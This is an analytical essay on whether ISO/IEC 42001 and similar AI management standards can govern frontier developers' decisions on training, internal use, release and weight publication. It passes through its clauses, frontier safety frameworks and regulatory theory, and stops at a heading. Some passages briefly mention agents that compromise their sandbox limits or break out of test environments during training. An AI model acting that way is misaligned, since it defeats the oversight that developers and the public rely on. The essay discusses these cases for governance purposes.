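# Whether organizational AI management standards fit frontier model developers

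## What are AI management standards, and what do frontier developers decide?

An AI management standard is a general standard or framework for how an organization governs its work with artificial intelligence. It covers who is responsible, how to look for risks, which safeguards to apply and how to check whether they work. The best-known example is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It is meant for any organization that provides or uses products and services built on AI, such as a hospital with a diagnostic tool or a bank that scores loan applications by machine.

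A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have to judge whether a model is too dangerous to build, use or share with others, sometimes long before it has any customers. People disagree about whether standards that suit hospitals and banks can also govern those judgments.

### Management systems

A management system is the set of policies, objectives, roles and processes by which an organization directs one area of its work, such as information security, the environment, quality or AI. It need not include software. Its elements include the organization's structure, division of responsibilities, planning and daily operation (ISO/IEC, 2023). Quality is the easiest area to start with because its standard, ISO 9001, is so widely used. *ISO 9001:2026*, an overview by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), reports that more than a million organizations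 in 189 countries use the standard. A new edition replaced the 2015 one this year and kept the core framework.

That framework centres on a four-step cycle: plan, do, check, act. NSAI's *ISO 9001 Quality Management Systems*, a guide from the Irish standards body, describes the cycle as the foundation of all ISO management system standards.

- **Plan.** Management sets an objective, say that customers return fewer than one brake in a thousand. It works out what could get in the way, such as poor steel from a supplier, and sets aside people and money.
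- **Do.** The firm makes brakes as planned, with the work instructions and checklists it drew up.
- **Check.** Staff measure the brakes and count the returns. Internal auditors look at whether people follow the processes, and the results go to a management review, a meeting at which those in charge ask whether the system is meeting its aims.
- **Act.** If three brakes in a thousand come back, the firm looks for the cause and removes it, so that the fault does not recur. Then it plans again.

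The requirement for how hard a brake must grip comes from a customer, a law or a technical standard for brakes, not from this cycle. ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), the final draft of the new edition, describes its requirements as complementary to requirements for products and services. ISO 9001 obliges the firm to meet those product requirements consistently. This division of labour causes little trouble with brakes, because others have already specified the numbers. Much of the dispute over frontier AI is about what happens when nobody has specified such requirements.

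The checking step relies heavily on audits. ISO defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and judging objectively how far it meets stated criteria. An organization can audit itself or invite an outside body to do so. The outside body may then issue a certificate attesting that the management system, within a stated scope, conforms to the standard.

### ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework

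ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same cycle to AI. It shares its clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions with the other ISO management system standards, so a company that already runs a quality or security system can extend that system instead of starting afresh. Organizations can be certified against the standard, which *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) identifies as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. Dhiman reads it as governing an organization's processes and leaving the meaning of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. The standard's introduction partly supports this reading. ISO/IEC write there that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and they leave organizations free to fill in crucial ones, including risk management, from other frameworks and their own experience.

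ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is guidance on managing AI risk and contains no requirements that an auditor could certify against. It describes how an organization can identify risks, analyse them, compare them with its own criteria and treat them. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the text unchanged as CEN/CLC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). The document follows the clauses of ISO 31000, a general guideline on risk management for any kind of organization, and adds advice on AI where its drafters saw a need. It adds no specific guidance to some parts of ISO 31000, such as the principle that risk management should be structured and comprehensive.

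Standards define "risk" differently. In the ISO 31000 family, it covers any deviation from an organization's objectives, good or bad, so it includes a product launch that sells better than planned as well as an accident. Other standards, especially safety standards, use the word only for possible harm. CEN/CLC warn in a note that this difference often causes confusion.

The third document, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is also guidance, published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its use is voluntary, and it does not come with certification. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and accountability across the organization, "map" covers the setting in which a system operates, "measure" covers assessing its risks, and "manage" covers responding to them. NIST designed the framework to apply to any sector and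 use case. In July 2024 the agency added a profile for generative AI, in which Dhiman counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions. NIST is now revising the framework itself, partly because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

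A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers also known as its weights, until the model predicts text well and then performs tasks well. A large run uses a great deal of computing power for weeks or months. The developer can save and test intermediate versions, and it can stop the run, but it cannot fully know beforehand what the finished model will be able to do. The model's abilities may also extend beyond its intended purpose. For example, a model trained to help programmers repair software may turn out to be very good at breaking into it.

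Definitions of frontier AI tend to mention danger as well as capability. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

Developers have published their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to safeguards and to decisions about development and release. Governments and companies endorsed the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In outline, the developer names a danger, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It then describes a capability threshold, the level of ability that would make the danger serious, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the framework calls for particular safeguards or for a decision such as holding the model back.

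The companies differ over who makes that decision. In the versions that Ziosi and colleagues compared in October 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" had the final say on whether certain measures were sufficient, and they had to share plans with the board and a separate trust. OpenAI gave responsibility to an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight to a board committee.

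Ziosi and colleagues found faults in both the frameworks and the international risk standards, and recommend combining the two. The frameworks contain mechanisms designed for frontier AI, but they often leave unexplained why a threshold is set where it is, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The international standards have a mature vocabulary and decades of use in fields such as medical devices, but they are abstract, were not written with frontier AI in mind, and are revised slowly. Applying the recommendation to ISO/IEC 42001 requires some caution, because Ziosi and colleagues deliberately excluded that standard. They focused on risk management standards, such as ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, whereas a management system standard covers how an organization runs its processes overall, including risk management.

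### Four decisions

Of the thousands of choices a frontier developer makes about a model, four do the most to determine who could be harmed and what the company could still do about it.

**Starting or continuing a training run.** The developer commits to creating abilities that nobody has yet measured, with no customer and perhaps no product in view. US agencies now plan on the assumption that a model can be dangerous before it is released. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own in pursuit of a goal. In these incidents, an agent takes significant actions that compromise the limits or security measures around it, without instruction from its operator or an attacker. The practices range from technical controls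 and monitoring to shutting the activity down and notifying the government.

**Using a model internally.** A company may never sell a new model but still use it for its own coding and research, including research towards the next model. The people an accident would affect may have no contract with the company and may not know the model exists.

**Offering the model to customers** usually means giving them access through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten safeguards, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Of the four decisions, this one looks most like providing an ordinary product or service.

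A frontier developer decides whether to publish a model's weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can download the model, run it privately and modify it, including by training away its safeguards. The developer cannot recall these copies, even if it later publishes a better version.

The decisions need not follow a fixed sequence. A company may use a model internally for months and then sell a restricted version, or train one and release nothing. Each decision also needs more than one possible answer. Ziosi and colleagues want developers to state in advance what a risk evaluation can lead to, such as proceeding, strengthening safeguards, stopping development or withholding release. A process that could never stop a training run would not govern it, however thoroughly the company documented the process.

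### Three questions about fit

Whether a standard "fits" a frontier developer involves at least three separate questions. Suppose a developer's tests suggest its new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and the developer publishes the weights anyway.

ISO/IEC 42001 is intended for organizations "providing or using products or services that utilize AI systems", and is also meant to help them develop AI systems responsibly. It is debatable whether this wording covers a bare set of weights, or a training run that has not yet produced anything. Each organization also sets the boundaries of its own management system, so a decision could be covered by the standard's wording but fall outside the system that a particular company has set up.

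A standard might clearly cover the release and require the developer to assess the risk and record the result, yet let the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable. The company in the example could then record the virus finding, judge the risk tolerable by its own criteria, and go ahead with the release.

An audit may not catch a bad decision. An auditor compares evidence with criteria, and if the developer wrote the criteria, the auditor may correctly find that everything conforms. A firm limit would help, but the auditor would still need to see the right records and know enough biology to judge whether the tests were any good.

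Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a law might forbid the release, while the auditors of the company's management system never look at releases.

### The two positions

One side holds that the standards are flexible enough because they apply to any organization and let it choose risks, criteria and safeguards that suit its situation. On this view, a frontier developer can write capability thresholds and the authority to halt training into its management system, and audits and improvement processes will then cover these like the rest of the system.

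The other side holds that the gaps are structural, because the standards were developed around products and services in use and let each organization decide how much risk to accept. On this view, a developer could meet every requirement and still train or release a model that endangers the public, and applying the requirements more diligently would not prevent it.

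## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require?

ISO/IEC 42001 is 51 pages long, according to ISO's catalogue page, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the main requirements. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. Annexes C and D give background on possible objectives, sources of risk and use alongside other standards.

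In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Much of what would matter most to a frontier developer in ISO/IEC 42001, such as the advice on release criteria, uses "should" or "can" and so is not required.

The 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001 is still current. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed only the first edition, with no amendments. Some national bodies sell versions dated 2026, but these contain the same text under a European designation. The British version, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), leaves the requirements and guidance unchanged.

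### Purpose, roles and boundaries

The scope statement refers to organizations that provide or use AI products and services, and Annex D adds those that develop them. A company that sells access to a chatbot therefore qualifies. Even a laboratory with no customers would probably qualify as a user if its staff write code with AI tools. It is harder to tell which of a company's activities its management system has to cover.

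Clause 4.1 first requires an organization to identify the external and internal circumstances that affect its AI work, such as laws, competitors, contracts and its own culture. It must also decide whether climate change is relevant, the only global problem that clauses 4 to 10 mention by name. Then it must consider the intended purpose of its AI systems and determine its own roles. This is easy for a hospital that buys a tool for spotting tumours on chest X-rays, because the tool's purpose is to flag suspicious scans and the hospital is a customer. It is harder for a frontier developer, which is producer, provider and user of the same model, and whose general-purpose model has no single purpose. The developer can list coding, writing and research as intended purposes without mentioning anything that makes the model dangerous.

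The organization also identifies its interested parties (clause 4.2). The definition covers anyone a decision can affect, so it can include members of the public who have never used the model. But the organization decides which of their requirements it will address through the management system.

Clause 4.3 requires the organization to set the boundaries of its AI management system, taking into account its circumstances and interested parties, and to document the result. The clause does not list activities that the system must cover. Under the standard's definitions, if the system covers only part of a company, "organization" means that part and "top management" means the people who direct it. A developer could therefore limit its system to the service it sells to customers, with the head of that service as top management, and exclude the team that trains new models. An auditor might question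 whether such a narrow scope reflects the company's circumstances, but could not point to a sentence that requires training to be included.

Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy, provide resources, assign responsibilities and integrate the management system's requirements into the organization's "business processes". A note allows "business" to be read broadly, as any activity core to the organization's purposes. Training models is surely core to a frontier developer, so the note gives some support to the view that the standard can cover training. That support is limited, because the note explains a word and adds no duty. It also belongs to the common text that ISO uses across its management system standards, presumably so that charities and public bodies do not feel excluded. A developer that has limited the management system's scope to the customer service can still leave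 training out, however broadly it reads "business".

### Risk criteria and risk assessment

Before it assesses any risks, the organization needs risk criteria. Clause 6.1.1 requires criteria that help distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, but does not supply any. Annex B recommends that the AI policy reflect, among other things, how much risk the organization is willing to take.

The hospital might decide that the tool must not miss more tumours than its radiologists do. A frontier developer might decide never to release a model that gives a novice meaningful help with a dangerous virus, or it might decide that such help is acceptable once management considers the safeguards good enough. Both of the developer's rules separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, so both appear to satisfy the clause.

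Clause 6.1.2 then lays down the steps of a risk assessment:

1. Identify risks that help or hinder the organization's AI objectives.
2. Assess the possible consequences for the organization, for individuals and for societies.
3. Assess the realistic likelihood of each risk, where applicable, and determine its level.
4. Compare the results with the risk criteria and decide which risks to treat first.

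The organization has to design the assessment process so that repeated assessments can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". A developer that tested one model with biologists over several weeks and the next with a ten-minute quiz would struggle to show that it met this requirement. The assessment must also cover consequences for societies, not only damage to the developer's own business.

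The first step is weaker because the organization looks for risks to its own objectives, which it writes itself. Annex C lists safety, meaning not endangering life, health, property or the environment, as a possible objective, but the annex is informative and leaves the choice to the organization. If a developer's objectives are reliable answers and satisfied customers, this step gives it little reason to think about viruses. The standard's definition of risk is broad enough to include unexpected benefits, but that does not give the developer more reason to consider them.

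These steps give a fair amount of instruction, even though the standard's introduction disclaims specific guidance on management processes, so the disclaimer makes more sense as a remark about method. ISO/IEC 42001 sets the steps and the records, and lets each organization decide how to estimate likelihood, which tests to run and how much risk to accept. Supporters of the flexible reading can fairly point out that organizations may borrow from other frameworks, including a frontier safety framework. But the standard does not require this, so a developer does not breach it by leaving such a framework out.

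### The impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an AI system impact assessment, a documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. Because it starts with the people affected, it partly makes up for the narrowness of the risk assessment, which starts with the organization's objectives. The hospital, for instance, would check whether its tool misses more tumours in some groups of patients than in others.

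Clause 6.1.4 requires a process for assessing what can result from the "development, provision or use" of AI systems. The next sentence requires the assessment to determine the potential consequences of deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, but does not mention development. It is therefore unclear whether the assessment must cover harm during training, such as harm from an agent that breaks out of its test environment. The controls in Annex A refer to impacts throughout a system's life cycle, which supports including such harm, at least for organizations that adopt those controls.

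Foreseeable misuse clearly covers a stranger using a released model to grow a virus. If a developer's tests point to that danger, clause 6.1.4 requires the developer to determine the potential consequences, document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. Considering the result is the only response the clause requires to a finding, however grave. The developer may share the result with interested parties where appropriate, but the clause does not require this.

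Dhiman describes the impact assessment as necessary where a system could have a high impact. The clause has no such condition, and clause 8.4 requires organizations to carry out these assessments at planned intervals or when they propose significant changes. Dhiman's description is closer to the guidance in Annex B, which recommends that the organization's procedures state the circumstances that call for an assessment. These can include how critical the purpose is, how complex the technology is and how sensitive the data are. A frontier model would very likely be complex enough to call for an assessment.

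Annex B also gives examples of societal impact, including greenhouse gas emissions, access to loans, election misinformation, national security and medical harm. Organizations should analyse how people could misuse their systems and consult experts where necessary. A developer could list help with making a virus under health or national security, but would have to identify that risk itself. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) is more detailed companion guidance. It covers failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse and has an annex on use with ISO/IEC 42001.

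### Risk treatment and the statement of applicability

After ranking its risks, the organization decides what to do about them, a step Clause 6.1.3 calls risk treatment. It chooses treatment options, determines the controls needed to carry them out, and compares those controls with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked a necessary one. It then adds any further controls the treatment requires. Under Annex A's opening paragraph, organizations need not use all the listed controls and may design their own.

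The organization records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies including or excluding each. It can justify excluding a control on the grounds that the risk assessment showed no need for it and no law or other outside rule requires it. The hospital did not build its X-ray tool, so it could reasonably exclude the control on preparing training data. It could also add a control of its own, such as having a radiologist read every scan the tool has cleared.

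A frontier developer can use the same procedure. It would struggle to justify excluding the controls on development, because development is its main activity. It could also add a control that stops training if a model passes a given biology test, and that control would be part of the management system like any other.

A note to the definition requires the statement to reflect all the risks the organization has identified and the controls it has established to address them, so a developer that has recorded the virus risk cannot leave it out. If nobody identified a risk, the statement will not show that it is missing.

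Finally, "designated management" approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risks (those that remain after treatment). The clause sets no upper limit on the risk they may accept, and it does not require them to be independent of the team that wants to release the model.

### The controls in Annex A

Annex A sorts its 38 controls into nine groups. Dhiman counts nine objectives, one per group, but the published table lists two for the life-cycle group, for a total of ten.

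| Group | Controls | What the organization does |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Writes an AI policy, aligns it with other policies and reviews it |
| A.3 Internal organization | 2 | Assigns roles and lets people report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records the data, tools, computing resources and staff a system depends on |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Assesses and records effects on individuals, groups and societies |
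| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Sets objectives, processes and criteria from design to operation |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Manages the acquisition, quality, origin and preparation of data |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Informs users, receives reports of harm and plans how to communicate incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Sets processes and objectives for responsible use and keeps to intended uses |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Divides responsibilities with suppliers, partners and customers |

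Of the 38 controls, 25 require the organization to "document" something. Far fewer require a particular outcome, and most of those refer to requirements the organization has written itself. For example, it must ensure that its data meet its own quality requirements. The control on reporting concerns (A.3.3) could matter a lot at a frontier developer, where employees may be the only people who know about a danger. For this control, Annex B recommends confidential or anonymous channels, protection from reprisals, and investigators with real powers.

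#### The life-cycle controls

The life-cycle group begins with two controls on managing development. The developer sets objectives for responsible development and builds measures to achieve them into its work (A.6.1.2). It also defines its processes for design and development (A.6.1.3). Annex B's advice on these processes is the part of the standard closest to a frontier safety framework. It recommends considering what tests to run, at which stages to assess impacts, what criteria a release must meet and whose approval each stage needs. The organization may define the stages itself, so a developer could include a stage that requires approval before training, or leave it out.

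Seven more controls cover a system from specification to operation. Under A.6.2.2, the developer specifies requirements for a new system or a material enhancement, and Annex B recommends recording why it wants to build the system. The annex also recommends revisiting the requirements when the system does not work as intended or new information arises, and gives the example of a project that becomes financially unfeasible. This recommendation could also apply to a project that becomes too dangerous, although the annex does not mention that case.

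The developer then documents the design (A.6.2.3). Annex B lists security threats such as "model stealing" among the things to record, which for a frontier developer would mean theft of the weights.

Control A.6.2.4 requires the developer to define how it will verify and validate the system, with criteria for using those measures. Annex B recommends a plan for evaluating risks to people and societies. Under the same guidance, an organization whose system cannot meet the criteria should reconsider or manage the system's intended use, performance requirements and effects on people. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025), a checklist from a certification body, lists the same three responses. Neither document mentions abandoning the system here. The advice is sensible for the hospital, because a tool that does badly on children's scans can still be useful for adults. But a developer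 whose model fails a safety test could argue that the same wording permits it to relax the test.

The deployment control (A.6.2.5) is firmer. The organization must "ensure that appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment", and Annex B suggests that these include passing tests, meeting performance targets and obtaining management's approval. A developer that requires its model to pass a biology test, then deploys the model after it fails, has breached the control. This is the closest the standard comes to a rule for holding a model back. However, the developer decides which requirements are appropriate, and it has already trained the model by the time the control applies.

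After deployment, the developer must provide for monitoring, repairs, updates and support (A.6.2.6). Annex B adds that the organization should consider whether unanticipated uses are appropriate. The developer must also supply technical documentation suited to users, partners and authorities (A.6.2.7), and the accompanying guidance mentions a rollback plan and switching off features. Under A.6.2.8, the developer decides in which phases to keep event logs. Logs are required only while the system is in use, so a developer could choose not to keep them during training.

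#### The controls on use

The three controls in A.9 concern an organization's own use of AI. The organization defines processes for responsible use (A.9.2), sets objectives for that use (A.9.3) and ensures that people use the system as intended and in line with its documentation (A.9.4).

Annex B's advice on A.9.2 covers systems the organization built as well as those it bought. It suggests that the organization consider required approvals, cost, approved sources and legal requirements before using a system. These examples don't include danger to outsiders, though safety is one of the possible objectives listed under A.9.3. For A.9.3, Annex B also recommends deciding where people should oversee the system, which can mean having reviewers with authority to override it.

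Control A.9.4 has more force when somebody else has defined the intended use. A hospital using a supplier's AI system has to follow the supplier's instructions, and an auditor can compare its practice with the manual. A frontier developer using its own model also writes the manual. If that manual permits the model to do research on its successor with little supervision, that use conforms to the control.

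### Operation, audit and correction

Clause 8 requires the organization to carry out the plans as part of its routine work. It must set criteria for its processes, implement its controls and monitor whether they are effective. If they do not achieve the intended results, it must consider corrective action. It must also repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals of its choosing and when significant changes are proposed or occur. The clause does not define a significant change, so a developer could treat every large training run as one, or only the launch of a new product.

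Clause 9 requires the organization to decide what to monitor and measure, how, and when. The organization must also conduct internal audits to check whether the management system meets the standard and the organization's own requirements, and whether people have put it into practice effectively. The auditors must be objective and impartial, and their results go to the relevant managers.

Top management then reviews the management system at planned intervals, considering audit results, measurements, past failures and changes in what interested parties need or expect. The review must produce decisions on improvement and on any changes to the system. Managers may also decide to withdraw a model, but the clause does not require them to consider it.

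Clause 10 covers what happens after a nonconformity, which the standard defines as the failure to fulfil a requirement. The organization must correct it, deal with the consequences, look for the causes and check for similar failures elsewhere. It must then act on what it finds and review whether the action worked. These requirements also apply when a developer breaks rules it set for itself. If its management system forbids releasing models above a certain capability threshold and a team releases one anyway, the company has to find out why and prevent a recurrence. If the system contains no such rule, the same release may not be a nonconformity, even if it does serious harm. In that case the company could still respond by improving the system, and clause 10.1 requires continual improvement, but it would not have to take the corrective steps described above.

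### What the standard leaves out

ISO/IEC 42001 contains no capability threshold, list of dangerous capabilities or minimum set of tests. It has no rule for when a developer must stop training, withhold a model from release or withdraw one, and it does not require anyone outside the company to approve a decision to train or release a model. The words "catastrophic", "biological" and "weapon" do not appear in it. Annex C describes seven sources of risk, from complex environments to faulty hardware. Its closest reference to a model with unforeseen abilities is a remark about the unknown limits of immature technology.

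These omissions arise because ISO/IEC 42001, as ISO describes it, is a way to manage AI risks and opportunities across an organization rather than the details of specific applications. ISO 9001 has the same kind of gap, but brake makers get their numerical requirements from other sources, and the hospital can turn to the rules for medical devices.

Law could likewise set a frontier developer's limits. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the Estonian standards body, describes the standard as a framework that helps organizations meet their legal obligations but does not replace the law. Clause 5.2 requires the AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. If a law banned releasing models above a stated capability threshold, a developer whose management system covered releases would have to commit to that limit. Where no such law applies, the developer still needs criteria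 for unacceptable risk, but it writes them itself.

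## Is the standard flexible enough to take in frontier risks?

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each organization to decide which risks are unacceptable. Supporters of the flexible reading argue that fixed limits would soon be out of date and that a developer knows its own models better than any committee does. Critics answer that this freedom also lets a company leave out the gravest risks.

### The case for flexibility

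Nothing in the standard stops a frontier developer from including its training runs in the management system, counting a pandemic among the possible consequences for societies, or adding a control that halts work on a model. Several notes in the text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces in full, make such additions easier. Under a note to clause 6.1.3, an organization can take extra controls from existing sources, and a frontier safety framework would qualify. A note to clause 6.1.4 suggests separate safety or security assessments for safety-critical systems, which could include an assessment by biosecurity experts. Under a note to clause 6.1.1, an organization may also use the definition of risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards. That definition covers only the probability and severity of harm.

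A developer could fit its safety framework into the standard with little redrafting. Capability thresholds would become risk criteria, dangerous-capability tests would become verification measures, and the power to stop a training run would become an assigned authority under clause 5.3. The standard would also require internal audits, management reviews and correction of failures, which a company's own policy may not.

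The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI that prepared the standard evidently intended this freedom. In the introduction to the final draft of October 2023, it wrote that organizations can apply the requirements "using a risk-based approach", so that the level of control suits each use of AI. It also mentioned the need to balance governance against innovation.

In announcing its certification, Anthropic (2025) described it as independent validation of a "comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, a web page listing the company's pledges, makes a similar claim. The company also described the certification as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2026) has since replaced with a third version. It did not make the stronger claim in the announcement that the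 policy was part of the certified system.

Some academics favour flexible rules for AI without defending ISO/IEC 42001 in particular. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, recommends binding principles for frontier developers that leave them some choice over how to comply. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. They want the law to require firms to keep looking for risks and managing them during training, testing and use. They expect uniform performance tests to work poorly for general-purpose models because these models have so many uses.

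### When it makes sense to require a plan

The theory behind this proposal predates current AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three ways to regulate a firm. A government can prescribe equipment or methods, limit results such as emissions, or require the firm to analyse its own hazards and plan for them. They call the last approach management-based regulation.

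Prescribing methods works well when firms are alike and their technology is stable, and limiting results works well when the government can measure them cheaply. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for requiring plans, because firms know more about their own processes than inspectors do. Meat inspectors, for instance, traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does not reveal microbes, and laboratory results can arrive after perishable food has left the plant. So the US government required food companies to find the points in their process where contamination could occur and set a limit at each.

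Frontier developers meet these conditions only in part. Catastrophes are rare, so a regulator cannot judge a developer by counting them, and training methods change quickly. But there are few frontier developers, whereas the US rules on chemical accidents covered thousands of sites. Coglianese and Lazer consider advance outside approval of plans too costly where each inspector has many sites to cover. They consider early outside involvement more useful where the criteria for a good plan are unclear, or where firms have reason to treat planning as a formality. Their reasoning favours outside approval for frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and their decisions are hard to judge. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require such approval.

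### Why a firm would carry out its plan

Coglianese and Lazer also model a firm's incentives in two steps. The firm first decides whether to plan, which costs *C* and has an expected payoff of E(*M*). After planning, it learns the actual payoff *M*, which may be negative, and decides whether to carry out the plan. The government can impose an expected penalty of *P₁* for not planning and *P₂* for planning without following through. A firm that considers only its own interests will plan if E(*M*) − *C* is greater than −*P₁*, and will carry out the plan if *M* is greater than −*P₂*. When both penalties are zero, the firm will plan only if E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and will carry out the plan only if *M* is positive.

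| Does planning pay the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Voluntary environmental management systems |
| No | Yes | Planning | A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan | A cleaner process that costs more than the firm expected |
| No | No | Both | Food safety |

The Massachusetts law requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not make them follow the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities nevertheless reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because those projects saved money.

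Some measures at a frontier developer probably resemble those projects. Protecting the weights from theft and preventing offensive answers benefit both the business and the public. Abandoning an expensive training run is different, because the company bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to people outside it. Coglianese and Lazer expect voluntary standards to suffice only where both planning and follow-through benefit the firm, and they add that some firms may adopt such standards merely for public relations. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organizations to carry out their risk treatment plans, but a company that doesn't risks losing its certificate and its customers' confidence rather than facing a legal penalty under the standard.

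Forcing firms to act on what they find can, however, discourage them from searching. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of discovering an improvement worth $1 million to it, so that searching is worth $100,000 on average. If it also has a 10% chance of discovering a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would make it adopt that measure at a cost of $2 million, searching loses the firm $100,000 on average, so it does not search. By the same logic, a developer that must stop training after a bad test result has a reason to test less, unless somebody also requires the tests and checks their quality.

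The record of management-based regulation is mixed. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower toxic emissions in US states with planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to plan. Those harms are common enough to count, so the results are weak evidence that such regulation prevents catastrophes. Coglianese and Crum also suggest that the worst outcome from a chatbot might be racial slurs or threats to customers, which are far milder than the harms that frontier safety frameworks address.

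They also warn that firms without continuing oversight may just "go through the motions". Coglianese and Lazer's account of early food inspections shows how this can happen. The US Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year and usually examined a single product line. That line was not running in about half of the visits, so inspectors could only review paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still violated them. Meat plants had inspectors permanently on site, but they could check only whether staff followed a plan, not whether the plan was any good.

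Firms also have little reason to list a hazard that is expensive to fix and that an inspector is unlikely to notice. This weakens the main argument for relying on their expertise, because a government needs that expertise most for these hazards.

### The reply: a text that accommodates everything demands little

Critics of ISO/IEC 42001 can accept the flexibility argument and still object that the standard allows measures for frontier risks without requiring them. A developer may add a capability threshold, but the standard treats a developer that adds none the same way.

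*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 among standards that mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and that were largely developed before frontier AI emerged. Risk management usually begins with a system's intended use, but much of the danger from a general-purpose model comes from other uses. ISO/IEC 42001 covers foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

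*CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a method for scoring the risks of AI systems, credits the standard with strengths in institutional governance but finds that it has no classification of AI failures and no way to score the risk of a particular system. A supporter could reply that developers can bring in both from elsewhere, but this answers the criticism only for developers that choose to do so.

Management-based regulation can demand much more than ISO/IEC 42001 does without fixing any numbers, as the food rules do. Each plant chooses its own limits, but it must have one for every critical point in its process. If it exceeds a limit, it must find the cause and keep contaminated products off the market. ISO/IEC 42001 requires criteria for unacceptable risk, but after treating a risk that exceeds them, management may accept whatever remains. The US Department of Agriculture also added its own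 limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to those the plants chose. Coglianese and Crum think flexible planning duties can be combined with specific rules where the danger is well understood.

A standard can name particular dangers and still apply to everyone. The published version of ISO/IEC 42001 requires organizations to decide whether climate change is relevant, a requirement that was not in the final draft. It is a mild requirement, but an auditor can cite it. The standard has no similar requirement for biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The critics are therefore right about how little the standard demands, but the omission is specific to this text, not inherent in management standards.

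### One developer, two management systems

A hypothetical frontier developer has two divisions. The research division trains a general-purpose model, uses it to write code for the next one, and sometimes publishes weights. The platform division sells access to the model through an API. Tests in the research division suggest that the newest model would give a novice real help in growing a dangerous virus. The platform division has added a filter that blocks requests for such help.

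The company could write either of these management systems, and both aim to meet ISO/IEC 42001.

| Part of the system | Minimal system | Extended system |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (4.3) | Customer access through the programming interface | Training, internal use, customer access and publication of weights |
| Top management (5.1) | Head of the platform division | Chief executive |
| Interested parties (4.2) | Customers and data protection authorities | Also the public and health authorities |
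| Objectives (6.2) | Keep the service running 99.9% of the time and answer complaints within two days | Also use or release no model above a threshold until outside testers have failed to break its safeguards |
| Risk criteria (6.1.1) | Accept any risk expected to cost the company less than $5 million | Set capability thresholds, one of which applies if the model doubles novices' scores on harmless stand-ins for virus work |
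| Impact assessment (6.1.4) | Before each product launch, covering spam, fraud and cheating in exams | Before and during training, before internal use and before release, covering weapons and cyberattacks as well |
| Controls (6.1.3) | A content filter and usage limits, without the controls on development | All the controls in Annex A, plus the tests and halting rule in the company's safety framework |
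| Power to stop (5.3) | The head of the division can suspend a customer | A Safety Board, with three of its five members from outside the company, can halt training, use or release |
| Internal audit (9.2) | Checks service records, complaints and the filter | Also checks whether staff ran the tests and obeyed the Safety Board |

### Could an auditor fault the minimal system?

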